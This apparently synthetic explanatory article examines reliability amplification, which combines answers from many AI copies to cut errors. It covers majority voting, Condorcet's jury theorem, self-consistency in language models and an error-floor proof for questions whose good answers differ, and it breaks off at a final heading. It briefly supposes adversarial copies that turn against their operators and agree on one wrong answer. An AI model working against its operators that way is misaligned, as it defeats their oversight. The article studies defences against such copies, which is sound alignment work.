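# Combining independent answers to raise reliability when correct answers cannot be recognised

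## The problem: many copies, many good answers, no way to check

People have long dealt with unreliable sources by asking several of them and combining the replies. The same method is fairly easy to apply to AI systems, since anyone who can run a system once can usually run it a hundred times. Suppose a system gives a bad answer 1% of the time. If its owner asks several runs of it the same question and uses some rule to settle on an answer, will the result be bad less than 1% of the time?

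Whether combining answers helps depends on the question. If the question is "What is 17 times 24?", every correct run returns 408. In a majority vote among three runs, a wrong number can win only if at least two runs go wrong. If each run fails 1% of the time, independently of the others, that happens about 3 times in 10,000. Designers of fault-tolerant computers use this method, and it works very well.

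Suppose the question is how a small hospital should prepare for a bad flu season. One run proposes moving routine surgery to the spring, another proposes hiring temporary nurses, and a third proposes a staff vaccination drive. All three plans could be good, but because they differ, a count gives each of them one vote. If the third run had instead produced a plan with a hidden flaw that left intensive care short of staff every weekend, each plan would still get one vote.

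The problem is hard when good answers differ from one another and nobody on hand can tell a good one from a bad one. A request for a program that sorts a list has many good answers, but anyone can run the programs on a few lists and throw out the ones that fail. A hospital can't test its plans for the coming winter this way before choosing one.

A *copy* is one run of the same system, or one member of a group of similar systems, answering the same question. A *good answer* is one that a person who knew the facts would accept, and a *bad answer* is one they would reject. The difficulty is usually that no such person is available. The *error rate*, written ε, is the probability that one copy gives a bad answer. The *answer distribution* is the probability of each answer a copy could give to one question. A *plurality vote* picks the answer that copies give most often; with two options it is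 a majority vote.

The two questions have different answer distributions, even if the error rate is 1% for both. In the multiplication, a single number has 99% of the probability. The hospital question may have that 99% spread over hundreds of good plans, so even the most likely good plan may be no more likely than a bad one.

### Where the problem comes from

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to build AI systems that try to do what their operators want), posed the problem in an October 2016 blog post, "Reliability amplification". He reposted it in 2019 in *Iterated Amplification*, his series of essays on one approach to alignment, as one of the "possible approaches" to problems he had left open.

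The need for it came out of an idea he had published earlier that month. *Capability amplification* (Christiano, 2016) starts from the difficulty of saying what a powerful AI system ought to do. Imitating people isn't enough if the system should improve on human judgment. Simple goals such as winning a game leave out nearly everything people care about, and a precise statement of what they do care about would be hopelessly complicated. So he proposed defining a transformation, which he called capability amplification, that turns a given system into a slower but somewhat better one, typically by using more computation and calling the system many times.

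His worked example is a system that can't answer whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. A user can still work out the answer by asking it other questions. She asks how solubility is measured and learns that it is the amount of a substance that dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. She then asks how much salt dissolves in a litre (360 grams) and how much sugar does (2 kilograms), and concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble as salt.

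The combination is more capable than the system it is built from, but also more fragile. If the copy that answered the question about salt had said 3,600 grams, the combination would have reached the opposite conclusion. A textbook section also titled *Iterated Amplification* gives the example of ten decisions that each go wrong 1% of the time. If any one failure spoils the whole, the whole fails 9.6% of the time. Christiano considered much longer computations. As an example, he assumed a time limit of one day and a system that needs one second per run, which allows 86,400 consecutive runs. At an error rate of 1%, more than 800 of them would go wrong.

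The second kind of amplification, *reliability amplification*, aims to solve this problem by combining copies with error rate ε into a system of similar ability with a much lower error rate. Christiano hoped to alternate the two kinds, increasing ability in one step and restoring reliability in the other, so that the system would end up both more capable and more reliable.

A separate step for this may not be needed. Richard Möhn later started a project to investigate this, using a scheme in which a model learns from an overseer who in turn uses the model's help. He wanted to know when repeated rounds of amplification and training would increase the overseer's failures and when they would reduce them. In his first report, *Training a tiny SupAmp model on easy tasks*, the trained model became more reliable than its overseer. Möhn called the result encouraging but warned that such a small setup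 doesn't yield many insights, and it would be a mistake to rely on it. One plausible explanation is that a learner tends towards the answer it sees most often, so it doesn't pick up the overseer's occasional mistakes. If so, the training amounts to a vote spread over many examples, which would help with questions like 17 times 24. It's much less clear that it would help with the hospital example.

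### What the problem asks for

Roughly stated, Christiano's problem starts with a distribution A over policies that is ε-close to a benign policy, for some small ε. The goal is to use A to implement another distribution, A⁺, that is δ-close to a benign policy of similar capability, where δ is far smaller than ε. He described this wording as still quite crude, and nearly every term in it needs explaining.

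A *policy* is a rule that assigns an output to every possible input. A system whose outputs depend on chance is a distribution over policies. A language model, for example, usually writes by computing probabilities for the next piece of text and drawing one at random. If all those random draws are fixed in advance, the model is a single policy, which always gives the same answer to the same question. Otherwise, each new copy of the model is a fresh draw from the distribution.

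A policy is *benign* if it does not work against the people it serves. A benign policy can still give wrong answers through incompetence. Christiano was mostly worried about copies that turn against their operators, but a bad answer, as defined above, can also be an honest mistake. The argument about combining copies covers both, as long as ε includes whichever failures one wants to remove.

A benign policy must also be benign on every input, as Christiano explained when a reader asked. The chance ε is therefore the chance of drawing a bad copy, not the share of questions that are too hard for the system. Suppose two systems each answer 1% of a long list of questions badly. The first has a 1% chance of failing on each question, so most of ten copies will probably answer any given question well, and a voting rule can help. The second always fails on the same 1% of questions and answers the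 rest perfectly, so ten copies faced with one of those questions give ten bad answers.

Christiano set aside the second system's problem as a separate one, *security amplification*, which is about making the inputs that cause failure harder to find. The textbook section *Iterated Amplification* separates the two a little less clearly. It introduces reliability amplification with a system that misbehaves "especially when faced with rare or unusual inputs", but later covers security amplification under its own heading.

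"ε-close" refers to *total variation distance*, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Take any event, compare the probabilities that the distributions P and Q assign to it, and look for the event where the gap is widest:

TV(P, Q) = max over events S of |P(S) − Q(S)|

The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they share no outcomes. If A is within 1% of a benign distribution, any outcome, however disastrous, is at most one percentage point more likely under A than under the benign distribution.

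An equivalent and more convenient picture is a mixture:

A = (1 − ε)·B + ε·M

Here B is benign and M can be anything. A copy comes from B with probability 1 − ε and from M with probability ε. Such a mixture is ε-close to benign, because the distance between A and B is ε times the distance between M and B, which is at most 1. Conversely, if A is within ε of some benign distribution, the part that the two have in common carries at least 1 − ε of A's probability. That part contains only benign policies, so it can serve as B, and the rest of A goes into M.

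Christiano calls the policy in M adversarial. The distance limits how often the bad part turns up but not what it does when it appears, so a guarantee has to hold even in the worst case, whether or not a malfunctioning system is plotting anything. This makes the problem harder than protecting a calculation against random faults. Two runs that make random errors on 17 times 24 will often return different wrong numbers, but two adversarial copies could both return the same wrong number.

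The word "implement" is less restrictive. The rules in *Capability amplification* carry over, so the implementer may start any number of copies, duplicate them, have them interact, use any other available tools and think about the question personally, as long as everything fits within the time limit. A failure to reach a small δ therefore needn't come from a shortage of copies. The phrase "of similar capability" rules out a system that always returns nothing, which would be harmless but useless.

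### The conditions behind ordinary redundancy

Christiano's statement does not require benign policies to agree with one another or to recognise one another's work. Two benign policies may give entirely different answers to the same question, and both answers may be fine. The triple-run computer avoids this problem because correct runs of the same calculation give the same answer, which lets a majority vote work.

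The vote needs *independent errors*, meaning that one copy's failure does not make another copy's failure more likely. Adding copies does not remove a *shared error*, which most or all copies make on the same question. The second system above makes only shared errors, because it always fails on the same 1% of questions.

Voting also works only if correct copies agree. On an open question, this requires a *canonical answer*, which is one of several good answers that nearly every correct copy gives. If all the correct copies in the hospital example had some reason to choose the temporary nurses, counting votes would work again, even though the other good plans were equally good.

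When the copies disagree, a judge might still be able to tell good answers from bad ones. *Recognisable quality* is the condition that a judge can do this better than by chance. The judge may be one of the copies or a *checker*, which is a person, program or model that accepts or rejects a proposed answer. Christiano hoped that aligned copies would meet this condition, because repeated rounds might turn even a slight edge in recognising good proposals into a large gain. Each copy's prediction of what the others will answer might also help, since it can carry information that the answers themselves lack.

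If all of this is missing, there may be an *error floor*, an error rate that no rule for combining the answers can get below, however many copies we run. In Christiano's example, each copy picks at random from 99 good answers and 1 bad one. If the copies with good answers have no way to agree with each other, can any rule bring the chance of a bad answer below 1%?

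## How a vote reduces error when correct copies agree

Take one question with a single good answer, such as 17 times 24, and put it to three copies. Each copy gives a bad answer with probability ε, independently of the other two. A majority vote goes wrong if exactly two copies fail or if all three do. The chance that two particular copies fail while the third succeeds is ε²(1 − ε), and there are three such pairs. The chance that all three fail is ε³. Adding these up gives

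P(majority is wrong) = 3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³ = 3ε² − 2ε³

For ε = 1%, this is 0.0003 − 0.000002 = 0.000298, or about the 3 in 10,000 (0.03%) mentioned earlier. A bad answer is then roughly 34 times rarer than from a single run. With five runs, the vote fails only if at least three copies fail, and the error drops to about 0.001%.

The formula slightly overstates the chance of a wrong majority, because it counts every case with two failures as one. If the two failed copies return different numbers, there is no majority, and the owner can see the disagreement and run more copies.

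The benefit shrinks as each copy's error rate ε rises. At ε = 40%, the vote fails 35.2% of the time. At 50%, it fails as often as a single copy. At 60%, it fails 64.8% of the time, so the owner would do better to ask only one copy.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the general result in 1785. His theorem covers a vote between two options, one of which is correct. The number of voters is odd, to avoid ties, and each voter independently picks the correct option with the same probability p. If p is above 1/2, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right, and its chance of being right approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. If p is below 1/2, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong, so a single voter is the best choice.

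The proof adds two voters to an odd-sized jury. The newcomers can change the result only if the existing jury splits by a single vote and both newcomers side with the minority. In that situation the other votes cancel, so one juror decides the matter and is right with probability p. The newcomers rescue a wrong decision with probability (1 − p)p² and spoil a right one with probability p(1 − p)². The difference is

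(1 − p)p² − p(1 − p)² = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

which is positive when p is above 1/2 and negative when p is below it. For a jury that grows from one member to three, this expression is the whole gain in accuracy. For larger juries it has to be multiplied by the chance that the other votes cancel, which doesn't affect its sign.

### Randomised yes/no algorithms

Computer scientists use the same argument for randomised algorithms, which toss coins as they run. The class BPP (bounded-error probabilistic polynomial time) contains the yes/no problems that some randomised algorithm answers correctly with probability at least 2/3 on every input. The algorithm's running time must grow no faster than some power of the input's length.

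The figure of 2/3 is arbitrary. Bun (2023), in *Lecture Notes 16* from a course on complexity theory, proves that any success rate above 1/2 by a fixed margin would define the same class. If the algorithm is right with probability at least 1/2 + γ, the expected number of right answers in k runs is at least k/2 + γk. The majority answer can then be wrong only if the number of right answers falls short of its expectation by more than γk. *Hoeffding's inequality*, which bounds how far a sum of independent random quantities strays from its expected value, limits the chance of that to 2·exp(−2γ²k), so k = ln(2/δ)/γ² runs are enough to bring the error down to δ.

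For an algorithm that is right 2/3 of the time, γ is 1/6, and reducing the chance of error to one in a million takes at most 523 runs. Reducing it to one in a trillion takes only about twice as many. A smaller edge over guessing increases the number of runs much more, because that number is inversely proportional to γ². Halving the edge quadruples the number of runs. If the edge shrinks exponentially with the length of the input, the number of runs grows exponentially and the method becomes impractical.

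Condorcet had to assume that voters are independent and that each is right more than half the time. A BPP algorithm meets both conditions by definition. Fresh coin tosses make its runs independent, and it must be right more often than not on every input. Repeated samples from a language model also use fresh random draws, but there is no guarantee that the model is right more than half the time on a given question.

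### More than two options

When a question has many possible answers, the correct one can win without a majority. Suppose n copies vote on a question with K possible answers, and each copy gives the most common answer with probability p₁ and the runner-up with probability p₂. The difference Δ = p₁ − p₂ determines how many copies the vote needs.

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, give a short proof. Pick one rival to the most common answer. Score each copy +1 if it gives the most common answer, −1 if it gives the rival, and 0 otherwise. The average score is at least Δ, so the expected total over n copies is at least nΔ. The rival can tie or win only if the total comes out at zero or below, and by Hoeffding's inequality the chance of that is at most exp(−nΔ²/2). There are K − 1 rivals, and the chance that at least one of them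 catches up is no more than the sum of their separate chances:

P(the vote misses the most common answer) ≤ (K − 1)·exp(−nΔ²/2)

Suppose a multiple-choice question has five options, and a copy picks the correct one 40% of the time, each of two wrong ones 20% of the time, and each of the other two 10%. A single copy is then wrong more often than not. The gap Δ is 0.2 and K − 1 is 4, so the bound falls to 1% at n = 2·ln(4/0.01)/0.2², or 300 copies. The bound is conservative, and a normal approximation suggests that about 100 would be enough. A gap of 0.1 would raise the 300 copies to about 1,200. The number of options matters far less. With 1,000 possible answers and a gap of 0.2, the bound gives 576 copies.

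In 2001, Christian List and Robert Goodin proved a version of the jury theorem for plurality votes among any number of options. Condorcet required voters to be right more than half the time. List and Goodin required only that each voter be more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one. If the voters are also independent, the chance that the correct option gets the most votes approaches 1 as the group grows. With two options, the two requirements are the same.

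How errors are distributed among wrong answers matters as much as how often they happen. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a model that is right only 30% of the time, yet its correct answer still wins the vote because its wrong answers are scattered. Christiano's adversarial copies would instead all give the same wrong answer. Even then, if every good copy gives the one correct answer, the gap between the correct and wrong answers is 1 − 2ε, or 0.98 at an error rate ε of 1%.

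The proof does not require the most common answer to be correct. Suppose a single copy gives the correct answer 35% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time. A vote among thousands of copies will then almost never be right. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) points out that if the correct answer leads on most test questions, larger votes can look better overall while making results worse on a hidden minority of questions.

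### Self-consistency in language models

In 2022 Xuezhi Wang and colleagues applied this kind of vote to language models and called it *self-consistency*. It builds on *chain-of-thought* prompting, in which the user prompts the model to write out its reasoning before answering. The user samples several chains of reasoning instead of one, with enough randomness that they differ. A program then extracts the final answer from each chain and returns the most common one. Two correct chains may solve a word problem in different ways, but they end with the same number.

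The early gains from voting were large. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, Google's PaLM-540B solved 56.5% of the school-level arithmetic word problems in GSM8K with a single chain of reasoning and 74.4% with a vote among 40 chains. Sampling more than about 40 added little.

Voting also helps newer and much smaller models. Dufour and colleagues compared one answer from OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model, with a vote among 50 samples. Voting raised accuracy from 63.3% to 77.7% on the competition problems of MATH-500 and from 38.0% to 49.8% on the harder OlympiadBench, but only from 65.2% to 65.3% on ROCStories, a test built on short everyday stories. They were examining a claim that small random changes to a model's weights uncover hidden specialists, and found that for strong models, plain sampling and voting explained most of the improvement.

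Voting benefits from sampling whole chains of reasoning. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that when a model writes its final answer, almost all the probability is on one option. The paper cautiously infers that the reasoning has usually settled the answer by then. If so, the useful variety comes from differences between the chains, and resampling only the last few words would repeat the same vote.

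The same paper reports that majority voting hurts small models on most hard science problems, as Condorcet's reversal would predict where the most common answer is wrong. In other cases, voting can have almost no effect. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested three-call votes on legal documents, counting a three-way tie as an error. With calls drawn from different prompting conditions, accuracy rose by 0.19 to 1.11 points on 30 test items. On 93 others, Gemini-3.5-Flash gained 0.36 points and another system, Jev, lost 1.02. Voting corrected some wrong answers but sometimes overruled the only correct call.

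*The Hitchhiker's Guide* also states that accuracy improves monotonically with the number of samples. This can be true of the average over a favourable set of questions, but it's false for any question on which a wrong answer is the most likely one.

### The limit of infinitely many samples

Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2025), in *Best-of-∞*, studied how voting performs as the number of samples grows without limit. They tested 11 open models on four sets of mathematics and science problems, generating at least 80 answers from each model to each problem. In the limit, the vote always returns the model's most common answer to a question, so its accuracy is the share of questions on which that answer is correct.

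A single randomly chosen answer from GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, was right about 76% of the time on the 2025 problems of the AIME mathematics contest. A vote among five answers was right 85% of the time, and the limit as the number of answers grows was 90%. On the remaining 10% of problems, more samples would only make the vote more likely to pick a wrong answer.

The only way past such a limit is to change the answer distribution. Komiyama and colleagues did this by mixing in samples from a second model, Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2. Its own limit was 73%, but the mixture reached 93.3% because the weaker model did well on some problems that the stronger one got wrong. Choosing the mixing weights requires problems with known answers, and weights that work well on one set of problems don't always work well on another. When they fitted weights on the 2024 contest and applied them to the 2025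 contest, the mixture did at least as well as its best member in 106 of 165 combinations of three models.

### When to stop sampling

Drawing a fixed number of samples wastes computation on easy questions. If the first few copies agree on 408, another 90 will hardly change the result. Komiyama and colleagues therefore sampled one answer at a time and stopped once they had enough evidence, by a set threshold, that the leading answer was the model's most common one. With GPT-OSS-20B on MATH-500, an average of 3 samples matched the accuracy of a fixed 10, and an average of about 10 matched a fixed 100.

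The stopping rule is simple with two options if one knows p₁, the probability of the more common answer, but not which answer it is. Each vote for an answer multiplies the odds that it is the more common one by p₁/(1 − p₁), and each vote against divides them by the same amount. Only the lead matters, then, and not the total. Huang, Ma and Zhou (2026), in *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers*, give the rule for an error of at most δ, which is to stop when the lead reaches

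ln((1 − δ)/δ) / ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)), rounded up

With δ = 1%, this is a lead of six votes if p₁ is 70% and a lead of three if it is 90%.

With more options, the exact calculation soon becomes too slow because it has to consider every way of matching the observed answers to the possible probabilities. Huang and colleagues proved that counting the two leading answers and lumping the rest together is enough. When the probabilities are known and the required confidence is very high, this rule needs no more samples, to leading order, than the exact method. In a simulation where the top answer had a probability of 50% and the runner-up 20%, it needed 18 samples on average at a confidence setting of 99%. An older rule that used no prior knowledge needed 44, though it identified the top answer slightly more often.

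They also tried the method on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The most common answer was correct 87.6% of the time, and the correct answer was among the top two 93.3% of the time. Their rule sometimes stopped early on an answer that would have come second in a longer vote, and occasionally that answer was the correct one. They leave open how to handle questions whose correct answer is not the most common one.

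Checking for a winner after every sample raises the risk of error, because each check is another chance to be misled by a lucky streak. *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that keeps the total chance of a false certificate below a chosen level no matter when the user stops. The user names a candidate answer in advance, and the test certifies it once it is convincingly ahead of the runner-up and also likelier than any answer that has yet to appear. An answer with probability u stays unseen through t samples with probability (1 − u)^t, so a serious rival is unlikely to stay unseen for long, and the user doesn't need to know K. Unless the candidate is very rare, the expected number of samples grows roughly as 1/Δ², and no valid test can do much better.

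Ota and colleagues stress that such a certificate does not guarantee correctness. One of their motivating examples is a model that scores how urgently emergency patients need care. A certificate would establish which score the model gives most often, but that score could still be wrong for the patient.

A user with a fixed budget of calls can stop once the remaining calls can't change which answer wins. For example, if one answer leads by 14 votes after 30 of 40 calls, the last 10 can't overturn that lead, though the winning answer may still be wrong. *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) shows that this kind of guarantee holds even if the user switches models or rewords the prompt midway, provided that each remaining call adds at most one vote and the earlier votes still count.

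### What three votes can certify

A user would want to know whether two extra calls are worth paying for before making three calls on every question. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) shows how much a user can learn about this for yes/no tasks by making two calls per question on a set of test questions with known answers.

If the model is right with probability q on a question, a three-vote majority is right with probability 3q² − 2q³, a gain of q(1 − q)(2q − 1) over one call. Since q varies between questions, average accuracy alone doesn't determine the average gain. For example, a model that is always right on some questions and always wrong on the others gains nothing. Comparing pairs of calls gives more information about the gain. Two calls disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), and the gain or loss from voting is at most q(1 − q),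 so three votes can't change accuracy by more than half the rate of disagreement. If pairs with exactly one right answer are more than twice as common as pairs with two wrong answers, three votes are more accurate on average than one, however difficulty varies between questions.

Liu tested this on separate sets of questions. When Llama 3.1-8B judged whether two questions were duplicates, the pairs of calls gave a lower bound of 0.70 points on the gain from a three-way vote, with 95% confidence. The observed gain after adding a third call was 3.22 points. When Phi-4-mini judged whether a sentence answered a question, the lower bound was 0.72 points and the observed gain was 4.65. Two calls to Qwen2.5-7B at a low randomness setting gave different answers on only about 0.6% of questions, which ruled out any gain above 0.46 points from a three-way vote.

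More randomness can therefore make a model worse on one call but better after a vote. With a high randomness setting, Phi-4-mini trailed Llama with a low one by 0.86 points on single calls but led by 1.04 points after five votes. Two calls confine three-vote accuracy to a range at most 12.5 points wide, but they can leave the accuracy of an infinite vote almost entirely undetermined, because that accuracy depends on whether q is just above or just below 1/2 on each question.

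### Answers that a program can match

All of these methods require a way to tell whether two copies have given the same answer. In Huang and colleagues' model, all an observer can do with two answers is check whether they are identical. *From Discovery to Decision* requires every vote to be for one of a fixed set of standard answers, and a method that merges several answers into a new one needs a separate proof.

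The tests behind the reported gains mostly meet this condition by design. GSM8K answers are numbers, AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and multiple-choice answers are letters. A program can extract the final answers and compare them, provided it treats equivalent forms such as 0.5 and 1/2 as the same. It cannot do this for the hospital's flu plan, which does not end in a short answer.

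## The error floor when good answers differ and cannot be recognised

Christiano's example is a version of the hospital's problem simple enough to calculate. Each copy picks with equal probability from 99 good answers and one bad one, so the error rate ε is 1%. The owner can run any number of copies and combine their answers by any rule, but she doesn't know which answer is bad and can't judge the answers herself.

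To see why no rule can guarantee less than 1%, number the answers from 1 to 100 and consider 100 possible situations. In situation 1 the bad answer is answer 1, in situation 2 it is answer 2, and so on. The copies behave identically in all of them, so whatever answers the owner collects, she was just as likely to collect them in any other situation. Let rᵢ be the probability that her rule returns answer i. Since the rule has only the copies' answers to work with, rᵢ is the same in every situation. In situation i the rule fails exactly when it returns answer i, so its error there is rᵢ. The rule has to return something, which means that

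r₁ + r₂ + … + r₁₀₀ = 1

If a hundred numbers add up to 1, at least one of them must be 1/100 or more. So the rule gives a bad answer at least 1% of the time in at least one situation.

The 1% floor applies to the average error as well as the worst case. If the bad answer is equally likely to be any of the 100, the average error is (r₁ + … + r₁₀₀)/100, which is exactly 1% for every rule. For example, always returning answer 1 fails every time in one of the 100 situations and never in the other 99, which gives the same average as picking a copy at random, which fails 1% of the time in every situation.

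The proof does not depend on the number of copies. After a million runs, each answer has come up about 10,000 times and the owner knows the answer distribution almost exactly, but the counts would be much the same whichever answer was bad. Agreement between copies doesn't help her. Two copies give the same answer 1% of the time, and in 1% of those cases it is the bad one.

Researchers in distributed computing use the same kind of argument to study networks of computers that must agree on one value even though some are faulty and may behave arbitrarily. *On the Validity of Consensus* (Civit, Gilbert and colleagues, 2023) shows that the problem is solvable only if any two situations that look alike to a non-faulty computer have an acceptable value in common. Christiano's example has 100 situations that look alike, and no answer is acceptable in all of them.

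In a York University course assignment, *Exercise #6* (2008), 13 processes each start with one of five values, up to three processes may be faulty, and the group must agree on a value that some correct process started with. Suppose that three values have three holders each and the other two have two each. No value is then safe to choose, because all of its holders could be faulty processes that invented their starting value but otherwise follow the protocol perfectly. With 16 processes, some value would always have at least four holders, and at least one of them would be correct. More generally, *Distributed Consensus Revisited* (Neiger, 1993) established that the number of correct processors a network needs depends on how many values are possible.

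### Three error rates

In Christiano's example, the bad answer is as common as each good one. If it were more or less common than each good answer, the outcome of a vote would change completely. The table keeps 99 equally likely good answers and one bad answer, and varies only the error rate. The vote breaks ties at random, and the figures for 1,000 copies at 0.5% and 2% are approximate.

| Error rate of one copy (ε) | Probability of each good answer | Error of a vote among 1,000 copies | Error as the number of copies grows without limit |
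|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.005% | 0.001% | 0% |
| 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2% | 0.990% | 60% | 100% |

At 0.5%, each good answer is about twice as common as the bad one. The vote succeeds if any good answer leads, but it needs many copies. With only three, at least two agree only about 3% of the time, so the vote is usually a random pick.

The bad answer appears 2% of the time. The good answers make up the other 98%, but that share is split among 99 different answers, so the bad answer is about twice as common as any one of them and wins almost every large vote. If the owner had picked one copy at random instead, her error would have stayed at 2%.

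If there are G equally likely good answers and B equally likely bad ones, each bad answer is more likely than any good one once the error rate ε exceeds B/(B + G). For 99 good answers and one bad answer, this threshold is 1%. Voting therefore begins to do harm at a lower error rate when a question has more good answers.

### A general rule for the floor

The argument extends to any answer distribution. The rule below is a fresh derivation from the 99-to-1 proof and not a published theorem.

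Suppose the owner has run enough copies to know the probability of every answer. She also knows that the bad answers have a total probability of at most ε, but she knows nothing else. So as far as she can tell, any set of answers with total probability at most ε could be the bad ones.

An answer with a probability above ε must be correct, because if it were wrong, it alone would push the error rate above the limit. If such an answer exists, a large enough plurality vote will return one. In the multiplication, 408 has a probability of 99%, so it could be wrong only if copies failed at least 99% of the time. *Multi-pseudodeterministic algorithms* (Goldreich, 2025) uses a similar threshold for algorithms that may return any of a few canonical answers.

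If no answer has a probability above ε, we can sort all the answers into m groups, each with a combined probability of at most ε. Any one group could be the complete set of bad answers, and the rule's error would then be the probability that it returns an answer from that group. These probabilities add up to 1 across the groups, so at least one is 1/m or more, and no rule can guarantee an error below 1/m.

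The bound is strongest when there are few groups, so merge any two that fit together within ε, and keep going until no two do. Now arrange the groups in a circle and add up the combined probabilities of all neighbouring pairs. Each group counts twice, so the total is 2. Each of the m pairs exceeds ε, so mε is less than 2. And because m groups of at most ε each must cover a total probability of 1, mε is at least 1. Therefore

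ε/2 < 1/m ≤ ε

Picking one copy at random guarantees an error of at most ε. When every answer has a frequency of at most ε, no rule can lower that bound by more than about half.

In the 99-to-1 example, every answer fills a group by itself, so there are 100 groups and the floor is 1%. At ε = 2%, the most common answer fills one group, and the other 99 answers form 49 pairs and one group with a single answer. That makes 51 groups and a bound of 1.96%, barely below the 2% of a random pick.

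The guaranteed maximum failure rate can drop by nearly half. Suppose one answer has a probability of 1% and 194 others have about 0.51% each, with ε = 1%. Any two answers have a combined probability above ε, so at most one is bad. If the most common answer is bad, a randomly chosen copy fails 1% of the time. An owner who lists the 195 different answers and picks one with equal probability fails about 0.51% of the time, whichever answer is bad.

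The rule depends on a value of ε that the samples don't supply. An answer with a probability of 1.005% is safe if the owner knows that ε is at most 0.5%, but may be bad if she knows only that ε is at most 2%. The limit must also hold for the question she is asking, not only on average over many questions.

### Essays and plans

Copies that write an essay or a hospital plan will almost never produce the same text twice. Every text therefore gets one vote, the tie-break picks one at random, and the error is the same as for a single copy. The general rule gives the same result, because when every answer has a tiny probability, groups of answers can be filled to a total probability of almost exactly ε. The floor is then almost exactly ε, so combining answers cannot even halve the error.

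Even translations of a single sentence can vary this much. *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (2020) drew 1,000 translations of each test sentence from machine translation models. On average, the different translations in a sample together covered between 16.4% and 57.8% of the model's probability, depending on the test data. For some sentences, no translation stood out. *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) calculates that two voters choosing among equally likely answers agree with a probability of about one divided by the number of answers.

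When good essays all differ, voting doesn't reduce errors, and it is harmless only if the bad essays are just as varied. Suppose every good essay is unique, but 1% of copies return the same bad text, perhaps a standard argument with a hidden mistake. The bad text wins as soon as it turns up twice. The error rate is 1.01% with 3 copies, 1.3% with 10, 27% with 100 and 99.95% with 1,000.

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, call a closely related effect the "bad mode problem". The *mode* is the most probable outcome, which a large enough vote returns. They imagine a model trained perfectly on data in which a fraction ε of the examples have each been replaced by one of 10 bad outputs. If a short sentence has 20 good translations, the mode is good as long as ε is below 1/3. If a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ possible good abstracts, ε must be below 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. When ε is small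 but above this limit, a single sample will almost never be bad, even though the mode is.

A vote is less likely than a search for the mode to select a very rare bad output, because it can only count outputs that turn up. If a bad abstract has a probability of one in a trillion, the owner would need to run trillions of copies before it came up twice. A bad answer with a probability of 1% is likely to repeat within a few hundred copies.

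Real training data contain such repeated outputs. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) found that the English side is empty in about 0.39% of the 1.9 million German-English pairs in Europarl, a collection of translated proceedings of the European Parliament. This makes the empty text the most common "sentence" on the English side. Since 0.39% is about 1 in 2⁸, a sentence whose translation involves more than eight two-way choices will typically have no single good translation as common as the empty one.

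Models trained on such data can show the same pattern. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) found that the most probable output of an English-German translation model was empty for more than half of the test sentences. Stahlberg and Byrne attributed this to the model's bias towards short translations, but Yoshida and colleagues argued that it could happen even with a perfect model. In a similar test of LLaMA-7B, an early open language model, they found that the most probable output was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts. Most of the prompts with a non-empty output asked for a fact with a single answer.

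These are old models, and an empty answer is easy to discard. In a translation model, the most probable outputs of a fixed, sufficient length were nearly always good. But the owner could remove the empty answers only because she could recognise them, so a repeated mistake that reads like a good essay would still be counted.

Voting can also be safer than a random pick, because it favours whichever kind of answer varies less. Yoshida and colleagues describe a set of 100-word stories in which each word has a 1 in 10 chance of being misspelt. Only about 1 sample in 38,000 has no mistakes, but each misspelt version of a story is rarer than the correct one, so the mode has no mistakes. However, finding the mode of such long texts would take far too many samples to be practical.

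### Good answers that split the vote

Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues studied this problem in causal reasoning in *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026). To learn from medical records whether a drug works, an analyst has to adjust for factors, such as age, that affect both who takes the drug and who recovers. Often adjusting for any one of several sets of factors is enough, so a question that asks for one such set has several correct answers.

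In their worked example, a model gives the same invalid answer 40% of the time and one of four equally likely valid answers the other 60%. Each valid answer has a probability of only 15%, so the invalid one leads by 25 points. Their theorem reverses the roles in the earlier bound for plurality votes, replacing K − 1 with the number of valid answers and Δ with the invalid answer's lead. In this example, the chance that a vote among 200 copies returns a valid answer is below 0.8%, compared with 60% for a single copy.

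They also looked at actual votes, using sets of eight answers that fairly small language models gave to questions with several valid answers. At least one answer was valid in 576 of these sets, but an invalid answer had the most votes outright in 226 of them, or 39%. Vote splitting may not explain every case, since the models often repeated the same causal mistake and most answers in some sets may have been wrong.

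Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested voting on plans in *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures*. They asked two models to plan disaster responses using 26 specialised tools, such as programs that map floods or assess damage. Each plan was a sequence of tools with fixed inputs and outputs, so a program could check whether two plans were identical. The models produced around 30 plans per task, and the vote selected the most common one.

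On 18 to 34 of the 183 tasks, depending on the model and sampling method, at least one copy found the correct plan but the vote selected a different one. Using more copies helped to find correct plans but not to select them. With GPT-4o-mini and one sampling method, the vote was correct on 131 tasks after eight plans. Further sampling raised the number of tasks with at least one correct plan from 143 to 153, but the vote still ended at 131.

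Chen and colleagues counted only one reference plan per task as correct, so some winning plans might have been good alternatives. To check, they examined 60 of the lost votes and found real mistakes in 57 of the winners. A typical mistake is passing a picture with its objects marked, instead of the original, to a program that looks for landslides. Such a plan runs without any technical error. With only one reference plan per task, the study can't measure how often good plans split the vote, but it shows that the most common plan can be wrong when a correct one is available.

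### What the proof assumes

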